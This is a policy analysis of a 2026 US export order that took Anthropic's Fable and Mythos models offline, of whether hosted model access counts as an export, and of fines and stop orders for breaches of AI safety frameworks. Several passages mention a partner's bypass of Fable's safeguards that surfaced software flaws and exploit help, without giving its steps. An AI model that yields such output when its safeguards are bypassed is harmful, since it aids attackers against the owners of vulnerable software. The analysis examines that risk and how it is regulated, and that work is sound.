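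Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). One of the four, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act the following month.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. He explained that "is informed" letters do not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). His explanation may be enough for the military-intelligence ground, but it does not obviously resolve the question about the 2018 act, which has its own process.

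### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Under the deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the US counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, showing controlled design files to a Canadian colleague in Seattle counts as exporting them to Canada. The rule does not apply to lawful permanent residents of the US.

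Unlike the Canadian colleague, who has seen the files, someone who asks Fable a question sees only the answer. The weights and code stay on servers that Anthropic controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a "release". BIS had also said in three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

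Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that the government might have been trying to control:

| Controlled item | Who would need a licence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees with access to the weights | Ordinary users never receive the weights, so the control would not reach them |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who ask for information needed to develop or use a controlled item | Most answers are harmless, so a total ban requires evidence that the filters do not work |
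| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | BIS had long treated remote use as outside export control |

Lutnick's letter applied to the models themselves and, in effect, to any use of them. He did not name any dangerous outputs or specify which controlled items the models would help someone develop. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was plausible on its face but doubted that remote use alone was an export. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to give BIS power over remote use, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked that power.

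The government's best argument probably rests on distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. If a competitor can copy much of a model's ability by asking it enough questions, providing access to the model resembles a transfer of technology. The Harvard essay replies that the deemed export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. This comparison weakens the government's case but doesn't settle it, because distillation can reproduce a valuable ability without recovering the original weights.

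BIS's November 2026 rule on remote computing does not settle the question either. It requires a licence for the chips that go into certain data centres, so the trigger is still a physical export.

A court could have answered the question in a lawsuit that Legion LegalTech, an American company, filed in Washington on 23 June. Legion had built its platform on Fable and had employees in Canada. It asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion argued that the order went beyond what the 2018 act and the law on emergency economic powers allow (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)). It also argued that the model's outputs were "informational materials", which the emergency powers law protects from such controls.

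No court appears to have ruled on Legion's claims. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and courts often dismiss challenges to orders that are no longer in force. They can make an exception if the government could easily do the same thing again, and Lutnick had expressly kept that option. The next company to receive such a letter will probably have to argue the same claims from the beginning.

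### A voluntary order and the request to OpenAI

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary system for testing models before release. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

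The executive order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing requirement. Axios reported that David Sacks, then the White House's chief AI adviser, had secured this restriction. But it only prevents officials from using that section as authority for licensing. Another section preserves every power that agencies already have by law, and Commerce relied on those powers when it wrote to Anthropic.

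Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Lutnick told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he wanted to be sure all relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

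OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June for around 20 companies. It had expected a staggered release, but not that each customer would need approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The law firm Steptoe noted that the list of companies was not public and that others had no way to apply. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. OpenAI planned a broad release within weeks.

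OpenAI had just seen Anthropic decline a request to pause and then lose its newest models worldwide, which gave it a reason to comply even though a request is, on paper, easier to refuse than a licence requirement. Kessler made the connection explicit in July, when a congressman asked him how the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's process.

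The informal practice seems to have continued into December, when Hashim and colleagues described the MONITOR Act as a way to formalise it. The public record does not show how many models officials have delayed, or for how long.

### How the order differed from a control list

A chip designer can calculate total processing performance before making a chip and look up the limit in a published regulation. Anthropic had no equivalent figure for Fable:

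| | Listed AI chip | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| What decides coverage | Published limits on processing performance and performance density | Two product names in a private letter |
| Advance warning | The manufacturer can calculate the values itself | Informal requests, then a letter effective immediately |
| Outside check | An independent laboratory confirms the specifications of some chips for China | CAISI tested the safeguards, but no standard sets a required result |
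| Route to approval | A licence application under a published review policy | Individual licence applications with no published criteria; in practice, daily talks |
| Other companies' products | Covered if they meet the same limits | Not covered, whatever their abilities |

The executive order could eventually supply a threshold, but its benchmark is classified, and officials share assessments with developers only "as appropriate". A developer might therefore learn that its model exceeded the threshold without knowing how to test its next one. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS had identified the technical parameters that concerned it, it could instead add them to the control list in a temporary category, 0Y521, so that all developers knew the threshold. BIS would first have to solve the measurement problems that have prevented developers from writing such a threshold.

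The letter's one clear advantage was speed. Congress and the 42 Wassenaar members have taken months or years to agree on controls, while Commerce acted three days after the release. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, but the company's own servers are a very effective chokepoint for a hosted model. Anthropic withdrew Fable worldwide in a few hours. A similar letter to a company that had published its model's weights would have achieved almost nothing.

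### The part played by developers' own thresholds

Anthropic's capability thresholds seem to have played no part in the order or its withdrawal. In its 12 June statement, the company defended Fable's safeguards and monitoring and cited thousands of hours of testing by governments, outside organisations and its own teams, but did not mention any of the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the published excerpts from the letters that eased the order, Lutnick refers to the risk of diversion and to "appropriate safeguards", but not to the policy.

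OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the most powerful of the three versions, did not reach the company's own Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. In tests on two web browsers, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. Officials still restricted the launch. A source told Axios that they had acted because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, so they were apparently comparing it with a competitor's product rather than with the threshold in OpenAI's framework.

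*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two standards the government might have had in mind. Under the first, it would restrict a model only if the model adds to what an adversary can already do. Under the second, it would restrict any model with a sensitive ability, even if similar models are widely available. The first standard keeps controls rare but requires officials to know what every other leading model can do. The second is easier to administer and could cover almost every frontier model.

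Anthropic assumes the first standard in its defence. It found in tests that several less capable models could identify the software flaws that Fable had identified in Amazon's report. Fable had also shown how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, blocking Fable denied attackers very little of what Amazon had demonstrated.

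The tests are weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked with more effort. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, and CAISI's reported opinion of the safeguards supports the company, but that opinion became public only at the end of the dispute. Hoefer also takes the second standard seriously, because a government cannot take back a capability that has spread.

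CAISI can already test models but, as Hoefer argues, a published standard for which findings lead to which restrictions is still missing. Anthropic has proposed part of such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A regulator could attach consequences to these scores. But if the companies both wrote the scale and did the scoring, it would have the same weakness as their capability thresholds.

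### The security case and the charge of leverage

Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards, that the result could help someone operate a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He described the order as a reluctant last resort. An administration official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own security systems, perhaps for a few weeks.

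Giving defenders more time is a reasonable aim, and the order's short duration is consistent with it. But the shutdown also left the partners who were using Mythos for defence without it for two weeks.

Officials may also have been concerned about Chinese access to Mythos. Semafor reported that the government thought Anthropic had given the model to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Hoefer mentions a separate, single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to the model. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with it. A list of approved customers might solve that problem where a better filter would not, which could explain why Lutnick restored Mythos through a list.

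Critics suspected that the government was punishing a company it disliked. In February and March, after a dispute over the use of AI in warfare and mass surveillance, the administration had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. In August, a judge found these measures "illegal and baseless" (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the administrative record behind them "slim".

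Anthropic has done less well in a second case, about a different rule. A divided appeals court panel in Washington let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

The evidence that politics drove the export order is circumstantial. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. But officials also restricted OpenAI's model within two weeks and let Anthropic's return within three. Kessler said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, but Commerce has not published that evaluation. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser whom Steptoe quotes, could not tell whether he was seeing "lawfare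 against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". A published threshold would have made the motive easier to judge, because outsiders could have checked whether officials treated equally capable models alike.

Anthropic accepted that the government should have some power of this kind, but objected to how the government used it. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block a model if a third-party assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In its statement of 12 June, the company asked for "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

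The bill Anthropic later drafted shows how demanding such a process could be. Under it, Commerce would have had to persuade a judge that Fable posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The evidence made public in June was a bypass that revealed a few software flaws other models could also find, which almost certainly would not have met that standard. Fable would then have stayed online while officials looked for stronger evidence, even if they had been right to worry about what the bypass might unlock next.

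## Fines, stop orders and what they do to the thresholds developers choose

The June 2026 export order kept Anthropic's newest public model offline for 18 days, although no official had found that the company had broken a rule. A developer that breaks its own safety framework risks much less under the state laws. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic took in about that much every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

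### What a breach can cost

| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | None in the act, but other laws still apply |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary breach | $1 million per violation per day | Court order to comply |
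| FRONTIER Act, breach of an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | Court order to comply; up to 10 years in prison if wilful |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Restriction or withdrawal of the model |
| US export law | Civil: $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Criminal: $1 million | Up to 20 years in prison; loss of the right to export |

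Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the attorney general can seek a fine if a developer fails to comply with its own framework, omits a required document, misleads the public about catastrophic risk or does not report an incident. The amount depends on the severity of the violation. The fine applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so. The Illinois General Assembly did not set one either, though it added a fine for skipping the yearly audit.

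Legislators had considered much larger fines. California legislators cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million before passing the bill, according to an analysis for the state Legislature. New York's original limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have capped fines at 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model that cost $500 million in computing power, the limits would have been $50 million and $150 million.

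The EU also ties its fine to the size of the company. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines for intentional or negligent breaches, and the law firm Freshfields notes that the turnover of the whole corporate group counts. For Google DeepMind, that means Alphabet's turnover, which was about $350 billion in 2024, and 3% of that is $10.5 billion.

Export law ties the civil fine to the value of the sale, which works well for a shipment of chips but less well for a $20 subscription, where a fixed amount of $300,000 per violation would apply instead. Commerce might count each foreign user as a separate violation, so if Anthropic had left Fable online for 1,000 foreign users in June, the fines could have reached $300 million. Losing trading rights can hurt a company more than a fine. In April 2018, BIS banned American companies from supplying the Chinese telecommunications company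 ZTE, which had broken an earlier settlement. Within a month, ZTE said its main operations had stopped. It then agreed to pay $1 billion to have the ban lifted.

### When a fine deters

A fine deters a breach if

chance of detection × fine > gain from the breach.

Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. The FRONTIER Act's fine of $1 million a day is about half a percent of that. Anthropic could easily pay it, but breaking a promise would be financially worthwhile only if the extra profit from the breach exceeded the fine. Revenue is a poor measure of that profit, because most of it would have come in without the breach and the company still made an operating loss that quarter.

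Suppose Anthropic has promised a two-week safety test before each release but skips it for a new model. If the model adds 5% to daily revenue, or $9.25 million, and half of that goes to running it, releasing two weeks early gains the company about $65 million.

| Maximum fine | Amount | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | Not even certain detection is enough |
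| FRONTIER Act, breach lasting 14 days | $14 million | Not even certain detection is enough |
| FRONTIER Act, breach lasting 180 days | $180 million | 36% |
| EU, 3% of $5.6 billion | $168 million | 39% |
| EU, 3% of $68 billion | $2.04 billion | 3% |

The maximum European fine varies so much because it depends on turnover in the previous financial year. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and about twelve times that a year later, or $5.6 billion and $68 billion a year at those rates. The maximum fine therefore lags behind the revenue of a company growing this fast.

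Under the FRONTIER Act, the fine would grow until the developer ran the missing test, if a court agreed that the breach continued until then. That would give a developer that had released too early a reason to run the test quickly. California's attorney general would have to find more violations to reach a large sum. The attorney general could use the state's unfair competition law, which SB 53 leaves in place, to seek up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 100,000 misled customers as a separate violation, the total could reach $250 million.

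These are maximum fines, and a court could impose much smaller ones. The chance of detection may also be low. If AI auditors caught only about one breach in eight, as the factory-paid auditors in Gujarat did, the fine would have to exceed $520 million to deter a gain of $65 million.

A developer that breaks a promise may lose more than the fine. Steptoe warns that companies that violate SB 53 could lose public goodwill. With a 50% chance of detection and a $1 million fine, Anthropic would need to expect other losses of about $129 million for the early release to become unprofitable. On the same assumption about running costs, losing customers worth about 1.5% of one quarter's revenue would be enough. Business customers can also write the framework into their contracts and leave if the developer breaks it.

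After an accident, victims could cite the broken promise as evidence of negligence. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages stops growing once the possible harm exceeds the company's assets. Customers may care little about a late test that caused no visible harm. An early release could also gain the company more than two weeks of sales if it led to contracts lasting several years.

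### Emergency orders

A stop order takes away the gain itself. Under the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to give the facts and main reasons for the finding in writing. If the department had published methods for judging such a risk, the Secretary would also have to apply them and attach the results.

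The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary decided there was no time. An order served on 1 March would take effect that day and proceed as follows:

- The developer could request a hearing until 11 March, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request.
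- At the hearing, the Secretary would have to share all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supported it.
- The provisional order would end by 15 April, after 45 days, unless the Secretary had replaced it with a final order based on a full finding.
- A final order would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it repeatedly, for up to 90 days at a time, but would need a new finding based on the facts at that point.

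The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The judge could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but filing the case would not suspend it. Until there was a final order, courts could hear only constitutional claims. A Secretary could therefore shut a model down for 45 days, let the order lapse and never have to defend the evidence in court. The Fable shutdown would have fitted within that period. The hearing would offer only limited protection, because the Secretary who issued the order would also decide whether to uphold it. ARI's blueprint would bring in a court after 72 hours.

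The $10 million daily fine might not be enough to make a developer obey a stop order. If the suspended model brought in a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, it would earn $37 million a day, or about $18.5 million after running costs. The threat of prison and a court order would probably do more to make the company comply. If it did, 45 days offline would cost it about $1.7 billion in sales, far more than the likely fine for most broken promises. The developer could not avoid the order by modifying the model, since the order would normally also cover modified versions and later models trained largely on the original's outputs.

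The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A letter like the one Anthropic received in June would be unenforceable if that risk was a substantial part of the reason for sending it. Commerce could still argue that it was acting against foreign espionage instead.

The Secretary could issue a stop order only when a risk was imminent, whether or not the developer had kept the promises in its framework. The order could forbid the use of a model until the developer had applied the safeguards its own framework required at that capability threshold. For breaches that pose no imminent risk, officials would have to rely on fines and court orders requiring compliance, and large fines can change what developers promise.

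### How a fine can reward vagueness

Suppose a developer does the same safety work whatever it promises, and each year has a 20% chance of running an important test late. It can promise to finish the test before every release, or promise to test "as appropriate". The strict promise brings in $3 million of extra profit from cautious customers. But a late test breaks that promise, and there is a 50% chance that someone finds out. Bad publicity and legal fees then cost the developer $10 million, on top of any fine. A late test does not clearly break the vague promise, so the developer neither gains nor loses by making it.

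| Fine | Value of the strict promise | Value of the vague promise |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3 million − 0.2 × 0.5 × $10 million = $2 million | 0 |
| $1 million | $3 million − 0.2 × 0.5 × $11 million = $1.9 million | 0 |
| $180 million | $3 million − 0.2 × 0.5 × $190 million = −$16 million | 0 |

California's fine is too small to deter the early release in Anthropic's case or to discourage this developer from making a strict promise. Under the largest fine, the developer would do better to promise less, and the public would lose a commitment it could check and get no additional safety work in return.

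A large fine can still work as intended if the developer can cheaply become more careful. If spending $500,000 would cut the chance of a late test from 20% to 2%, the strict promise would be worth $600,000 to the developer even with the $180 million fine. The incentive to be vague is strongest for promises that even a careful company might break, such as a fixed date for a new kind of test.

### Frameworks before and after SB 53

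If SB 53 encouraged vagueness, frameworks should have become harder to enforce after September 2025, when developers knew the law was coming.

The leading companies' revisions follow no clear pattern. Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment in February 2026, eight weeks after the law took effect. But OpenAI had loosened its rule on release in April 2025, before the law existed, and Google DeepMind mostly added coverage in April 2026.

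Anthropic's change is also weak evidence by itself. The company blamed competition, and its models were getting closer to the thresholds at which the old commitment would have become burdensome. The commitment was in a voluntary policy, separate from the framework Anthropic had written to comply with SB 53, so weakening it would have done little to protect the company from a fine for breaking that framework.

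The separate framework is a clearer sign that the law affects how companies write their promises. Anthropic put some commitments in a document it calls voluntary, which limited the ones the state can enforce directly. It may simply have wanted a short legal text that could stay stable while the main policy changes several times a year.

Researchers could test the effect more carefully, using the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 as a baseline. Readers who did not know the date of each version could count the promises an outsider can check, such as deadlines and numerical limits. Researchers could then compare companies above California's $500 million revenue threshold with those below it. The groups would be small, and the EU's duties, which began in August 2025, would affect many of the same companies. A much larger fine, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would make any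 effect easier to see.

### Protecting strict promises

Officials can rule out the vaguest promises by setting minimum contents for every framework, as the FRONTIER Act would require. Legislators can also write a specific duty into the law, which would apply whatever a company had promised. After the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containing models to the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). But a developer whose framework went beyond the minimum could still reduce its legal risk by cutting the framework back to that minimum, and officials would have to write the minimum while the tests are still unreliable.

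California, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act require companies to publish their reasons for changing a framework, which may discourage a company that cares about its reputation from weakening a promise. But officials cannot reject the reasons, and a company whose first framework was vague has no specific promise to weaken and therefore no change to explain.

A stronger law could require 60 days' notice before a developer weakened a promise, and keep the old promise in force for any model already in training. This would stop a developer from loosening a threshold just as its model was about to cross it. The delay would keep a bad test in use for longer, but officials could let a developer switch early if an independent expert confirmed that the new test was better. Officials would also have to decide which changes weakened a promise, which is hard when a revision both corrects a policy and loosens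 it, as Anthropic's did in October 2024.

An adequacy assessment most directly addresses the incentive to make vague promises, because the assessor can object to poor safeguards whatever the framework says. If an assessor were just as likely to catch the late test under the vague promise, and the consequences were the same, the developer would gain nothing by being vague, and the strict promise would be worth $3 million more at any level of fine. The EU comes closest to this approach, because the Commission can fine a company that ignores a request to reduce a risk, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The approach depends on assessors who can recognise inadequate safeguards and are independent enough to report them.

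If all developers had to use the same thresholds, none could gain an advantage by setting looser ones. If the companies negotiated these thresholds, they would probably settle on ones that the least careful of them could accept. An agreement between competitors to hold back products might also violate antitrust law, so a public authority would probably have to set or approve the thresholds. But a mistake in a shared threshold would affect every company, whereas under separate frameworks one developer can notice a danger that another has missed.

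Legislators could also offer a safe harbour that waives the fine if the promise went beyond the official minimum and the developer reported the breach within 30 days and repaired it. A developer that met those conditions would value the strict promise at $2 million again, even under the largest fine. American securities law has had a similar protection since 1995. Congress did not want fear of lawsuits to stop companies from publishing forecasts, so it partly shielded them from liability for forecasts that turn out wrong, as long as they include meaningful warnings.

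A developer could abuse a safe harbour by skipping a promised test whenever a release was urgent and reporting the breach afterwards. The safe harbour should therefore exclude deliberate breaches and cover only the first breach of each promise. It should also leave victims free to sue, since reporting a breach does not compensate anyone the model has harmed.
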